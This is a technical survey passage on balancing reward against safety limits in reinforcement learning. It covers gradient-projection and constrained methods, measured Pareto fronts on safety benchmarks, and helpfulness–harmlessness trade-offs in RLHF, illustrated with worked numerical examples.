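The gradient of an objective is the direction in which a small change to the parameters improves it fastest. Two gradients conflict when the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, because a small step along either one makes the other objective worse.

PCRPO, the method in *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, removes the conflicting part of each gradient. Let $g_r$ be the direction that raises return fastest and $g_c$ the direction that lowers cost fastest. If they conflict, the program computes

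$$g_r^+ = g_r - \frac{g_r \cdot g_c}{|g_c|^2}\,g_c, \qquad g_c^+ = g_c - \frac{g_c \cdot g_r}{|g_r|^2}\,g_r,$$

and follows their average. If they don't conflict, it follows the average of the original gradients.

Suppose the robot has two controls, its speed and how early it slows down for corners. More speed raises the reward, so $g_r = (4, 0)$. Less speed and earlier slowing both reduce damage, so $g_c = (-1, 1)$. The table compares a step along the average of the gradients with a step along the average of their projections.

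| Method | Change in controls | Gain in reward | Reduction in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (1.5, 0.5) | 6 | −1 |
| Average of projections | (1, 1.5) | 4 | 0.5 |

Following the plain average would increase the cost, while the projected step improves both objectives. In general, a small projected step makes neither objective worse. This is a better argument for projection than the one Gu and colleagues give, which is that projection gives longer steps than plain averaging when gradients conflict. If the gradients are nearly opposite and one is much longer than the other, both projections shrink towards zero but the plain average stays long.

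At a point on the front where the two gradients are exactly opposite, both projections are zero and the agent stops, so PCRPO's convergence result covers angles below 180 degrees. The stopping point depends on where the agent started, so PCRPO needs another rule to steer it to the limit. The engineer sets a band around the limit. When cost is above the band, the program only lowers cost. When cost is below the band, it only raises return, and when cost is inside the band, it combines the gradients.

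For a robot mixing A and C, raising the return always raises the cost. With a limit of 5 and a band from 4.4 to 5.6, a robot that starts with a low cost stops at 4.4 and earns 0.6 units less reward than it would at the limit. If the band shrinks to nothing during training, the robot can reach the limit. When Gu and colleagues shrank the band this way in an experiment with a simulated walking robot, the cost converged to the limit.

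The researchers also compared PCRPO with three earlier methods on two simulated robots with speed limits. On the one-legged Hopper, PCRPO earned more reward than all three and stayed within the limit, which two of the others struggled to do. On the four-legged Ant, it again stayed within the limit and earned a reward comparable to the others. The only other method that stayed within the limit earned less. In some other tests, the researchers ignored safety for the first 640,000 steps to encourage exploration. Ignoring safety is harmless in simulation but would be unacceptable for a robot on a street.

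#### Several rewards and a limit

An agent with several rewards can also face conflicts between them. *Safe and Balanced* extends the approach to this case with an algorithm called CR-MOPO. When the agent breaks a limit by more than a small tolerance, the program takes a step to lower that cost. Otherwise it looks for the direction $v$ that helps the worst-served reward the most:

$$\max_v \; \min_i \left\{ w_i\, g_i \cdot v - \frac{\psi_1}{2}\, v^\top H v - \frac{\psi_2}{2}\, |v - v_0|^2 \right\}.$$

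Here $g_i$ is the gradient of reward $i$, $w_i$ is its weight and $v_0$ is the weighted sum of all the gradients. The $\psi_1$ term limits how much the policy changes, and the $\psi_2$ term keeps the direction close to $v_0$. The program estimates the gradients from a limited number of runs, and errors in these estimates also affect the weights, which can bias the direction. The program can reduce this bias by changing the weights slowly from one update to the next.

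After training, the program randomly picks one of the policies that passed the cost check. Gu and colleagues prove that, in problems small enough to store in a table, this policy's expected shortfall from the safe Pareto front and its expected excess over the limit both shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of updates. Their guarantee still allows a small violation of the limit at any finite $T$.

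They compared CR-MOPO with LP3 on two simulated robots with a cost limit of 1.5, and reported these approximate rewards.

| Robot and reward | LP3 | CR-MOPO |
|---|---|---|
| Walker, movement | over 250 | over 800 |
| Walker, height | about 800 | over 600 |
| Humanoid, moving left | about 400 | at least 400 |
| Humanoid, moving forward | about 300 | about 600 |

On the humanoid, CR-MOPO did at least as well as LP3 on both rewards, but on the walker LP3 seems to have kept the higher score for height, in which case neither method dominates the other. Gu and colleagues call their results remarkably better and suggest that this is because CR-MOPO pushes policies right up to the limit. If LP3 stayed further below the limit, its humanoid policy might also be undominated once cost counts as an objective.

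#### Turning objectives into constraints

CoMOGA, the algorithm of Kim and colleagues, doesn't average gradients at all. It turns each reward into a requirement to improve by a certain amount, then finds the smallest change to the parameters that satisfies these requirements and the safety limits:

$$\min_\Delta \; \Delta^\top H \Delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_i \cdot \Delta \ge w_i e_i \text{ for every } i, \quad J_{C_k}(\pi) + b_k \cdot \Delta \le d_k \text{ for every } k.$$

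The number $e_i$ is the largest gain in reward $i$ that one step of the maximum size could produce if nothing else mattered. The preference $w_i$ sets the share of that gain that the program targets. If the resulting step is too long, the program shortens it. If the current policy already breaks a limit, the program takes a recovery step based only on safety.

Suppose the robot has rewards for speed and energy saving, with gradients (4, 0) and (−1, 1), equal preferences of 0.5 and a maximum step length of 0.1. Suppose also that $H$ is the identity matrix, so step length is ordinary distance. The largest possible gains are 0.4 and 0.14, so the program requires gains of 0.2 and 0.07. The smallest step that gives both is (0.05, 0.12), provided it meets the safety limits. This step is slightly too long, but shortening it to 0.1 still gives gains of about 0.15 and 0.05.

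Kim and colleagues tested CoMOGA on two legged robots and on four navigation tasks with obstacles. It met every limit and had the highest hypervolume in all six tasks. LP3 broke a limit in at least one of the navigation tasks. When the researchers replaced CoMOGA's treatment of limits with Lagrange multipliers, its control of cost on the legged robots became unstable. When they kept CoMOGA's treatment of limits but combined the rewards in a weighted sum, the robots stayed safe but the hypervolume was lower. These results suggest that both parts of the method helped.

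However, CoMOGA may cover only a narrow part of the front. Moving along a front always makes at least one objective worse, which CoMOGA's updates avoid, so an agent that reaches the middle can't move to the ends. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, but their sparsity score doesn't detect it because it measures the gaps between neighbouring points relative to the width of the front that the method found. A method that finds ten evenly spaced points in a small region scores as well as one that spreads ten points evenly over the whole front. Hypervolume is more useful here because it is lower when the ends are missing.

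### One policy for many limits

An owner may want a strict limit near a school and a looser one on an industrial estate. Instead of training a separate agent for each, an engineer can give the network the limit $d$ as an input alongside the current state:

$$\pi(a \mid s, d).$$

During training, the program draws a new limit for each run and adjusts the policy to meet it. It can use any of the methods above, but a multiplier method needs a separate multiplier for each limit, or a second network that predicts the multiplier from the limit.

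The limit is a better input than the Lagrange multiplier because many limits can share a multiplier. For the five routes, the best multiplier is 1 for every limit between 2 and 8, so a network that receives only the multiplier gets the same input for a limit of 3 as for a limit of 7. A network that receives the limit $d$ can learn to take route A on a share $(d-2)/6$ of mornings, which is 1/6 for a limit of 3 and 5/6 for a limit of 7.

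Huang and colleagues used LP3 to derive an algorithm that learns a set of policies for cases in which the engineer doesn't know the exact limit in advance. CoMOGA instead keeps the safety limits fixed and covers many preferences between rewards. It computes an updated policy for each preference, then trains a single network to imitate all of them, so the owner can later change the preference without retraining.

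A network that takes the limit as an input may meet the limits it saw in training but exceed others. If it learned to take A on 55% of mornings for a limit of 5, the expected cost would be 5.3. An engineer can avoid this by training separate policies for a few limits and choosing between them at random. If the robot with the speed dial has one policy with a cost of 1 and another with a cost of 9, choosing each half the time gives an expected cost of 5 and a reward of 12, while the best single setting with that cost earns 13.4. The network is useful if it recovers most of this difference without exceeding the limit.

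### Keeping to the limit while learning

The methods so far aim for a safe policy at the end of training, but the agent may break the limit many times during training. These violations are harmless in simulation but could hurt people on a real street. To stay safe throughout, the agent should run only policies it knows to be safe, but to find better policies it has to try ones it doesn't yet know are safe.

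Li and colleagues propose an algorithm, CSTRL (2026), to address this problem. The engineer must supply one policy that stays strictly below the limit and know its expected cost. For a self-driving car, this policy could be a slow, cautious controller with fixed rules. CSTRL then mixes it with the policies the algorithm is trying out.

In each round, the program works through the following steps.

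1. **Estimate rewards and costs.** For each state and action, it averages the rewards and costs seen so far and calculates a margin of error. The margin shrinks with experience, roughly halving when the number of visits quadruples.
2. **Choose a policy to try.** It adds the margin to each reward, so little-known actions look attractive. It also subtracts the margin from each cost, so it doesn't rule out a policy that might turn out to be safe.
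3. **Work out the worst case.** For the chosen policy, it adds the margin to each cost and assumes the least favourable transition probabilities that fit the data. This gives an upper bound $U$ on the expected cost.
4. **Mix in the safe policy.** If $U$ is above the limit, it runs the known safe policy with probability

$$\psi = \frac{U - d}{U - J_C(\pi_{\text{safe}})}$$

and the new policy otherwise. If $U$ is within the limit, it runs the new policy.

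Suppose the limit is 5 and the known safe policy, route C, has a cost of 2. If the new policy has a worst-case cost of 8, the robot takes C with probability (8 − 5)/(8 − 2) = 1/2. When more data lower the worst case to 6, the probability falls to 1/4. In both cases, the expected cost is at most 5.

#### What the guarantee covers

Li and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy the agent runs during learning keeps its expected cost within the limit, and so does the final policy. They call this zero constraint violation. But the expected cost they guarantee is an average over the random draw of a policy. If the robot draws the new policy, it follows that policy for the whole run, and the new policy's own expected cost may be above the limit. On the first run, before the program has any data, the new policy chooses every action at random. If a run can cost at most 10, the robot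 takes C with probability 5/8 and drives at random otherwise. The expected cost is at most 5, but people who live near the robot might not consider this safe. The version of CSTRL for limits on single steps has the same weakness, because it also limits an expected cost.

For a given preference between rewards, CSTRL searches for the safe policy with the smallest smooth Tchebycheff distance from the ideal point. Li and colleagues prove that varying the preference can reach every point on the safe Pareto front if policies may choose at random. The program returns a single policy, built from the average of the occupancy measures during learning. To locate the ideal point, it also has to search for the best safe policy on each reward separately, so with two rewards it needs three runs per round.

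After $T$ rounds, the final policy's shortfall from the best safe policy is at most of order $1/\sqrt{T}$. The bound also depends strongly on how safe the known policy is. Its largest term is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\bigl(d - J_C(\pi_{\text{safe}})\bigr)^2}.$$

With a limit of 5, replacing a safe policy that has a cost of 2 with one that has a cost of 4 shrinks the safety margin from 3 to 1. This makes the term nine times as large, and the program would need 81 times as many rounds to bring it back to its original size. The best policy to supply is therefore the one with the lowest known cost, even if it earns very little reward.

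A second version, PF-CSTRL, explores safely without being given a preference. It can then compute a safe policy for any preference the owner chooses, without further runs. The error has an additional term of order $1/\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the number of planning steps on a computer. These steps put nobody at risk, so the program can run many of them.

#### When no safe policy is known

If the engineer has a safe policy but doesn't know its cost, the program first runs it repeatedly until it has a reliable estimate. These runs are all safe, and Li and colleagues' formula puts their number at no more than about 1,760 when there is one limit with a margin of 3, a maximum cost of 10 per run, a million planned rounds and a 1% chance of failure.

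If the engineer has no safe policy, the agent must find one by trial and error, and can break the limit while it does so. The total violation stays below a constant that doesn't grow with the length of training, but the constant can be large. The theory asks for a number of rounds of order

$$\frac{H^4 S^2 A + nH^2}{\varrho^2},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in a run, $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $n$ is the number of limits and $\varrho$ is the largest margin that any policy achieves. For a small town with 100 states, 5 actions, 10 steps per run, one limit and a margin of 3, this comes to more than 50 million, before constants and logarithms. Worst-case bounds are often far too pessimistic, but this one shows how much it helps to start with even one slow, dull policy that the engineer already knows to be safe.

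## Fronts measured on safety benchmarks, 2019 to 2026

Worst-case bounds don't show how much reward a trained agent gives up in practice to become safer. To measure this, researchers train agents in simulation under different limits or penalty weights and plot each agent's average return against its average cost. The agents that no other agent dominates form the measured front. The tasks usually come from a benchmark, a shared set of tests that lets research groups compare results.

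### Safety Gym

OpenAI released an influential benchmark, Safety Gym, in 2019. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) describes its three simulated robots: Point, which slides over a flat surface; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which walks on four legs. Each robot can be set to reach a goal, press a highlighted button or push a box to a goal, while avoiding danger zones, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. There are 18 environments with such hazards and 9 without. The program rearranges the layout before every run, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a path.

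The cost is 1 for each step in which the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. A run lasts 1,000 steps, and the experiments limit the average total cost per run to 25, so the robot can be unsafe on an average of 2.5% of its steps. The cost does not depend on severity. Touching a vase for one step counts as much as hitting a gremlin, and standing in a danger zone for ten steps counts ten times as much.

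The benchmark's comparison rule ranks every agent that meets the limit above every agent that doesn't. If two agents meet it after the same amount of training, one dominates the other when it is at least as good on both return and cost rate, and better on at least one. The cost rate is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps, so it measures the harm done while learning. Ray and colleagues concede that a run with wild swings in cost can have the same rate as a steady one. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that many benchmark studies compare only the return and cost of the final policy.

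Ray and colleagues use a limit on the final policy's cost because, they argue, once a system meets a safety requirement, lowering the cost further generally doesn't make it meaningfully safer. This is plausible for a speed limit but less so for Safety Gym's own costs, since a robot with 24 unsafe steps per run seems less safe than one with 2. They also defend the cost rate on the grounds that equal sums of cost typically carry equal risk, even below the limit. If that holds during training, it should also hold for the finished policy.

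The table shows their results, averaged over three training runs in each of the 18 environments. The numbers are relative to PPO, a standard algorithm that here ignores cost. TRPO is an older algorithm that restricts the size of each policy change.

| Algorithm | Return | Excess over the limit | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
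| TRPO with a multiplier | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

Constrained policy optimisation kept most of the return but also more than half of the excess cost, which contradicted its inventors' earlier results. The multiplier methods came close to the cost limit but lost at least two thirds of the return. Some of that loss came from poor learning. Doggo learned to walk and do its tasks under PPO without a limit, but its average return was zero when PPO used a multiplier. A better algorithm might have found a safe way to walk, so the hazards may not make the tasks impossible.

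### Eight measured fronts

Safety Gym's results use a single limit, so they don't show how return varies with the limit. Spoor and colleagues measured this on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor released in 2023. In four of them (Circle, Goal, Button and Push), the Point robot moves around hazards. In the other four, simulated walkers called Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant run as fast as they can without exceeding a speed limit.

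For each task they trained PPO agents with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10. They repeated every setting with ten seeds, the numbers that start a program's random choices, and averaged return and cost over the last 5% of training. They also compared three ways of meeting a given limit: a fixed multiplier chosen from the measured front, the ordinary multiplier update and a PID update. Each method had two limits per task, which brings the total to

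$$8 \times (25 + 3 \times 2) \times 10 = 2{,}480 \text{ runs}.$$

On Circle, the front is steep up to a cost of about 20 and nearly flat beyond it. On Button, the slope is roughly constant. On Hopper, the front is steep below a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again.

Extra safety reduces reward more where a front is steep than where it is flat. On Goal, agents with the ordinary update earned a reward of 22.8 under a limit of 25 but only 6.6 under a limit of 10. The authors stress that a steep slope doesn't mean a task is hard to learn. They also describe the speed tasks as more restrictive than the navigation tasks because the speed tasks have steeper slopes. This comparison is doubtful because the slopes depend on the scale of the returns. Returns on the speed tasks run into the thousands, and dividing them all by 1,000 would flatten the slopes without changing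 any robot's behaviour.

At each update in this experiment, the program rescales the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient, so a multiplier of 1 gives both the same influence. Here too, then, the multiplier doesn't set a fixed exchange rate between reward and cost. On a smooth front, the direction that raises return is exactly opposite to the one that lowers cost. With exact gradients, the two would therefore cancel only at a multiplier of 1, and any other value would push the policy towards one end of the front. The spread of measured points must depend partly on noise in the gradients and on when training stops, so an engineer can't infer the slope of these fronts from the multiplier.

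#### Results at a limit of 25

The next table gives the average and standard deviation over ten training runs for two of the tasks.

| Task | Method | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | Fixed multiplier | 45.16 ± 1.06 | 4.75 ± 3.93 |
| Circle | Ordinary update | 41.80 ± 10.25 | 19.94 ± 7.73 |
| Circle | PID update | 46.10 ± 0.96 | 23.37 ± 6.63 |
| Goal | Fixed multiplier | 23.80 ± 0.92 | 25.48 ± 1.82 |
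| Goal | Ordinary update | 22.83 ± 1.85 | 25.52 ± 0.56 |
| Goal | PID update | 24.73 ± 0.70 | 30.84 ± 1.98 |

On Circle, all three methods meet the cost limit, and the PID update has the highest return, so it is the best choice for an owner who cares only about return once the limit is met. If lower cost is also an objective, the fixed multiplier is undominated too, and many owners would prefer it because its cost is about 19 units lower and its return is less than 1 unit lower. If the limit were 10, the fixed multiplier would have the highest return of the methods that meet it.

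On Goal, all three methods exceed the limit, so none of them wins. The fixed multiplier's excess of 0.48 could be chance, because its average over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 1.82, has a standard error of about 0.58. The PID update exceeds the limit by 5.84, about nine standard errors, which is much stronger evidence of a real excess.

Many agents can also be unsafe even when their average cost is below the limit. If the costs on Circle follow a bell curve, about 40% of the agents trained with the PID update exceed the limit of 25, although their average is 23.37. Someone who trains and deploys only one agent would then have about a 40% chance of getting an unsafe one. Spoor and colleagues therefore ask whether engineers should train with a stricter limit than the one they need.

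The researchers chose the fixed multipliers using fronts they had smoothed before drawing. On Button, the multiplier meant to produce a cost of 25 produced 14.1 instead, which they attribute to the smoothing.

Because the best method changes with the limit, they advise testing each method at several limits, including one on a steep part of the front and one on a flatter part. They suggest limits of 20 and 150 for Circle, 15 and 40 for Goal, and 5, 200 and 400 for Hopper. They tried only one setting of the PID update, with the derivative term switched off, so their results don't establish how well PID control can perform.

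### Rankings on industrial planning problems

Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025), in *SafeOR-Gym*, built nine simulated problems from operations research, such as scheduling power stations, blending chemicals and managing stock. They ran eight safe learning algorithms on them and looked for the ones that were Pareto-efficient on average reward and average constraint violation. Their written definition rules out an algorithm only if another is better on both objectives, which is the test for weak Pareto optimality, but they seem to have used the ordinary definition. On the stock problem, every algorithm had zero violation, so all eight would pass the weak test, but they list only the one with the highest reward.

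To rank the efficient algorithms, they rescale reward and violation to run from 0 to 1 and compute

$$S_\alpha = \alpha \tilde R - (1-\alpha)\tilde C,$$

where $\tilde R$ is the rescaled reward, $\tilde C$ is the rescaled violation and $\alpha$ is the weight on reward. They try 101 values of $\alpha$ and name as best performer the algorithm that wins over the largest share of them.

One problem is a gas plant with three compressors. The agent decides how hard to run each compressor, when to service it and how much gas to buy elsewhere. The reward is minus the money spent, and the violations include late maintenance and unmet demand. Four algorithms are Pareto efficient on this problem: TRPOLag, FOCOPS, SACLag and SACPID. TRPOLag adds a Lagrange multiplier to TRPO, FOCOPS makes small policy changes using a simpler approximation, and SACLag and SACPID learn from stored experience.

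| Algorithm | Reward | Violation | Wins when the weight on reward is |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPOLag | −1,273 | 20 | below 0.36 |
| FOCOPS | −1,143 | 616 | 0.36 to 0.60 |
| SACLag and SACPID | −274 | 11,461 | above 0.60 |

SACLag and SACPID count as the best performers because they win over the widest range, even though their violation is more than 450 times the limit of 25. SACLag had the highest rates of unmet demand and maintenance failure, so it probably saved money by producing too little. TRPOLag would win under Safety Gym's rule because it was the only one of the eight algorithms to meet the limit.

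Ramanujam and colleagues warn that rescaling can shrink large differences in violation and so favour algorithms with high rewards. Rescaling also makes the ranking depend on the worst-performing algorithms. DDPGLag had both the lowest reward and the highest violation on this problem, so it set one end of each scale. Without it, the switching points would move from 0.36 and 0.60 to about 0.29 and 0.52, even though the other algorithms' results would be the same.

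An algorithm can also dominate all its competitors and still be unsafe. On a chemical plant scheduling problem, TRPOLag was the only Pareto-efficient algorithm, but its violation was 71, nearly three times the limit.

### Why a measured front differs from the true one

Any trained policy is achievable, so the true front must pass through its true values or lie beyond them. Imperfect training therefore makes a measured front too pessimistic. The gap can be measured in the power station problem, which is simple enough for an optimisation program to solve exactly. The cheapest schedule that respects every constraint costs 197,258. The best agent without violations, trained with FOCOPS, spent 220,312, about 12% more.

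Nobody knows the exact solution to most benchmark tasks, but there are other signs that training fell short of it. Spoor and colleagues repeated part of the Circle experiment with a different learning algorithm, SAC, and only five seeds. They found a less favourable front with a different shape, so at most one of the two fronts can be the task's true front.

Hopper's front is suspicious because its slope increases again above a cost of 300, which can't happen on the true front if an owner may choose between policies at random. Under a limit of 400, agents trained with the ordinary update averaged a return of 1,683 at a cost of 358. Under a limit of 25, agents trained with the same method averaged the same return at a cost of 25. Agents trained with the fixed multiplier for the higher limit averaged 1,980 at a cost of 429. Using one of these riskier agents on 82% of runs and one of the agents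 trained for the limit of 25 on the rest would also give an average cost of 358, but a return of about 1,927. The size of this gain is uncertain because the return of 1,980 has a standard error of about 200.

Averaging over seeds also lowers a curved front. If two training runs for the robot with the speed dial end at costs of 1 and 9, their average is the expected result of choosing between the two trained robots at random. The best single setting with the same average cost of 5 gets more reward.

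#### Noise and selection

Measurement noise can make a front look better than it is. Suppose an engineer trains 25 delivery robots that all have a true reward of 6 and a true cost of 5. She measures each robot's reward over a limited number of runs, with a standard error of 0.5. The highest of the 25 measurements will be about 7 on average. If she keeps only the undominated points, she keeps the luckiest measurements, so the plotted front lies above every robot's true reward.

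So a measured front is a lower estimate of the true one only if the engineer has removed this selection effect. To remove it, she can freeze the policies after training, choose the undominated ones using one set of test runs, and plot their results from a new set. In the example, the chosen robot would average about 6 in the new runs. Averages from the end of training are less suitable because the policy is still changing.

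A fair comparison also needs the same training time, number of seeds and tuning effort for every method, with the limits chosen before anybody sees the results. Ray and colleagues tuned their algorithms by hand and caution that their settings may not show any algorithm at its best. A good plot includes the dominated policies, error bars for both return and cost, and the share of trained agents that break the limit. Straight lines between the points are justified only if the owner is willing to choose between policies at random; otherwise, the front should be drawn as a staircase.

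#### From simulation to real machines

The Safety-Gymnasium and SafeOR-Gym fronts come from simulators, which never match a real machine exactly. One response is to train the agent in many varied simulations. *SPiDR*, by Yarden As, Chengrui Qu and colleagues, describes this approach as practical but prone to unsafe behaviour. Methods that guard against the worst case offer proofs of safety but are hard to apply to large problems.

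Even a change within a simulation can change which algorithms are on the front. When Ramanujam and colleagues added random breakdowns to the gas plant and retrained the agents, FOCOPS dropped off the front and two other algorithms joined it. Another algorithm, OnCRPO, had its violation rise from 26, just over the limit, to 103.

Policies whose cost is already at the limit are the most likely to exceed it after such changes. If damage on real streets were 10% higher than the simulator predicted, the equal mixture of routes A and C would have a cost of 5.5, above the limit of 5, while route C would have a cost of 2.2. An owner could therefore start with a policy well inside the limit, measure its cost on the street, and move along the front only while the measured cost stays within the limit.

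## Training language models between helpfulness and harmlessness, 2022 to 2026

A language model is also a policy. Its state is the user's prompt and the text it has written so far, its actions are the next pieces of text, and a run produces a response. No simulator can measure how good a response is, so developers ask people to compare pairs of responses and train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. They then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). When developers use one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, the two scores replace return and cost.

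Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance that people prefer response $y$ to response $y'$ depends on the gap between their scores:

$$\Pr(y \text{ preferred to } y' \mid x) = \sigma\bigl(R(x,y) - R(x,y')\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Suppose a user asks how to open a locked car without the key. One response gives full instructions and another suggests calling a locksmith. If people find the instructions more helpful 88% of the time, the first response's helpfulness score should be 2 points higher than the second's, because $\sigma(2)$ is 0.88. Adding 5 to both scores would leave the predicted 88% unchanged.

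### Anthropic's two datasets

In April 2022, Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic measured the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They collected a separate dataset for each aim. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a model for help with writing, questions and plans, and chose the better of two responses at each step. For harmlessness, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model into harmful responses, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful one.

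A reward model trained mainly on either the helpfulness or the harmlessness dataset did much worse than chance on the other. This means that the response a helpfulness model prefers is usually the more harmful one, at least on prompts that people wrote to cause trouble. It is stronger evidence of conflict than a score near chance, which would mean only that the two qualities were unrelated. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) also reports a tension in more recent reward models, although harmlessness training improved their scores on tests that penalise superficially helpful answers.

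To remedy this, Bai and colleagues trained one reward model on both datasets. The resulting assistants were very helpful and much less harmful, while assistants trained only for helpfulness were far easier to provoke. Larger reward models did better on both datasets and depended less on the ratio in which the researchers mixed them. That ratio implicitly sets the weight of each objective, so a developer who wants a different balance has to change the data and train again.

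### A limit on harm

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) replaced this hidden weight with an explicit limit. Their crowdworkers first labelled each response as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm. They then ranked pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For the locked car, they could rank the full instructions first for helpfulness and last for harmlessness, without deciding which mattered more.

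The helpfulness rankings train a reward model $R$ and the harmlessness rankings train a cost model $C$. The cost model needs something extra because comparisons fix only the gaps between scores, and a limit is meaningless if somebody can add 5 to every cost. The safety labels solve this problem. If $y_w$ is the more harmful response in a pair and $y_l$ the less harmful one, the training program minimises

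$$-\log\sigma\bigl(C(y_w) - C(y_l)\bigr) - \log\sigma\bigl(s_w C(y_w)\bigr) - \log\sigma\bigl(s_l C(y_l)\bigr),$$

where each $s$ is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The first term learns the ranking. The other two push unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it, so zero becomes the boundary between them.

Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero. Since training can't guarantee this, they limited the expected cost instead:

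$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\bigl[R(x,y)\bigr] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\bigl[C(x,y)\bigr] \le d.$$

(They write $d$ with the opposite sign.) Training alternates between updating the language model and updating a Lagrange multiplier, which rises when the expected cost is over the limit. They ran three rounds of this on Alpaca-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. From the second round on, they also attacked the model and added the prompts that exposed weaknesses to those used in training. Human judges found the final model both more helpful and less harmful than the original, and the method handled the trade-off better than fixed weights did.

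A limit on the average cost still allows some very harmful responses, because safe responses can have negative costs that offset them. For example, nine safe responses with a cost of −1 each and one very harmful response with a cost of 9 average to zero. The delivery robot's damage is never below zero, so a careful day can offset a careless one by no more than the limit itself. Dai and colleagues describe $d$ as controlling the probability of harmful responses, but it does so only indirectly. To limit that probability directly, a developer could give each unsafe response a cost of 1 and each safe one a cost of 0.

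### Several balances from fewer training runs

Each run of Safe RLHF gives one model. To trace a front, a developer could train a model for each of several limits, or for each of several weights in a weighted sum. The second approach, multi-objective RLHF, maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[w R_h(x,y) + (1-w) R_s(x,y)\bigr] - \beta\, \text{KL}\bigl(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\bigr),$$

where $R_h$ scores helpfulness, $R_s$ scores harmlessness and $w$ is the weight on helpfulness. The last term is standard in RLHF. It penalises the model for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ from which training started, partly because reward models are less reliable on unfamiliar text.

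This penalty also changes how a weighted sum behaves. It plays the same role as the entropy bonus that Lu and colleagues added for simulated robots, so each weight selects a single policy instead of jumping between corners of the front. The best policy is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{w R_h(x,y) + (1-w) R_s(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Suppose the reference model gives the two responses about the locked car equally often. The full instructions score 2 points higher on helpfulness and 2 points lower on harmlessness than the other response. The table shows how often the trained model gives the full instructions.

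| Weight on helpfulness | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 27% | under 0.1% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.55 | 55% | 88% |
| 0.75 | 73% | over 99.9% |

Evenly spaced weights give well-spread results when the penalty is strong. When it is weak, nearly all the change happens close to a weight of 0.5, so the developer has little to choose from besides the two extremes.

#### Averaging trained models

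Multi-objective RLHF needs a full training run for every weight. In 2023 Alexandre Ramé and colleagues published a cheaper method, rewarded soups. The developer trains one model per objective, all from the same starting point, and then averages their parameters:

$$\theta_w = w\,\theta_h + (1-w)\,\theta_s.$$

Two training runs then give as many models as the developer likes, since computing an average takes very little time.

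A network's behaviour is not a linear function of its parameters, so it isn't obvious that averaging them should work. But suppose that, close to the starting point, the log-probabilities of the model's responses change linearly with the parameters, apart from the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training has then added $R_h/\beta$ to the helpfulness expert's log-probabilities and $R_s/\beta$ to the harmlessness expert's. Averaging the parameters averages these additions, which gives exactly the best policy for the weighted sum of the rewards. For the locked car with $\beta = 1$, the experts give full instructions 88% and 12% of the time. The average with three quarters of the weight on the first gives them 73% of the time, as in the table. The further training moves the experts from their starting point, the less reason there is to expect this match.

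#### Adding a margin to preference training

Zhanhui Zhou and colleagues proposed another shortcut in 2023, called MODPO. It extends direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on people's comparisons without running reinforcement learning. DPO relies on solving the formula for the best policy backwards. If a policy is the best one for a reward, its log-probabilities reveal that reward, up to a constant for each prompt. With two objectives, the same step gives

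$$R_h(x,y) = \frac{1}{w}\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - (1-w)R_s(x,y)\right) + \text{constant}.$$

MODPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the policy until it predicts people's helpfulness choices. For a pair in which people found $y_w$ more helpful than $y_l$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{1}{w}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - (1-w)\bigl(R_s(x,y_w) - R_s(x,y_l)\bigr)\right]\right).$$

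The last term is a margin that accounts for how much harmlessness the preferred response gives up. For the locked car, the margin is $-2(1-w)$. With $w = 0.25$ and $\beta = 1$, the loss is smallest when the model gives full instructions 27% of the time, which again matches the table. The developer still needs a reward model for harmlessness and a separate training run for each weight. But each run uses a fixed set of pairs, so the model doesn't have to write new responses during training.

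### Pareto stationarity

All these methods need somebody to choose a weight or a limit. Gradient methods look instead for changes to the model that improve every objective at once, and stop when there are none. A model's parameters $\theta$ are Pareto stationary if no direction raises every objective at a first-order rate. An equivalent condition is that some weighted average of the gradients is zero:

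$$\sum_i c_i \nabla J_i(\theta) = 0, \qquad c_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i c_i = 1.$$

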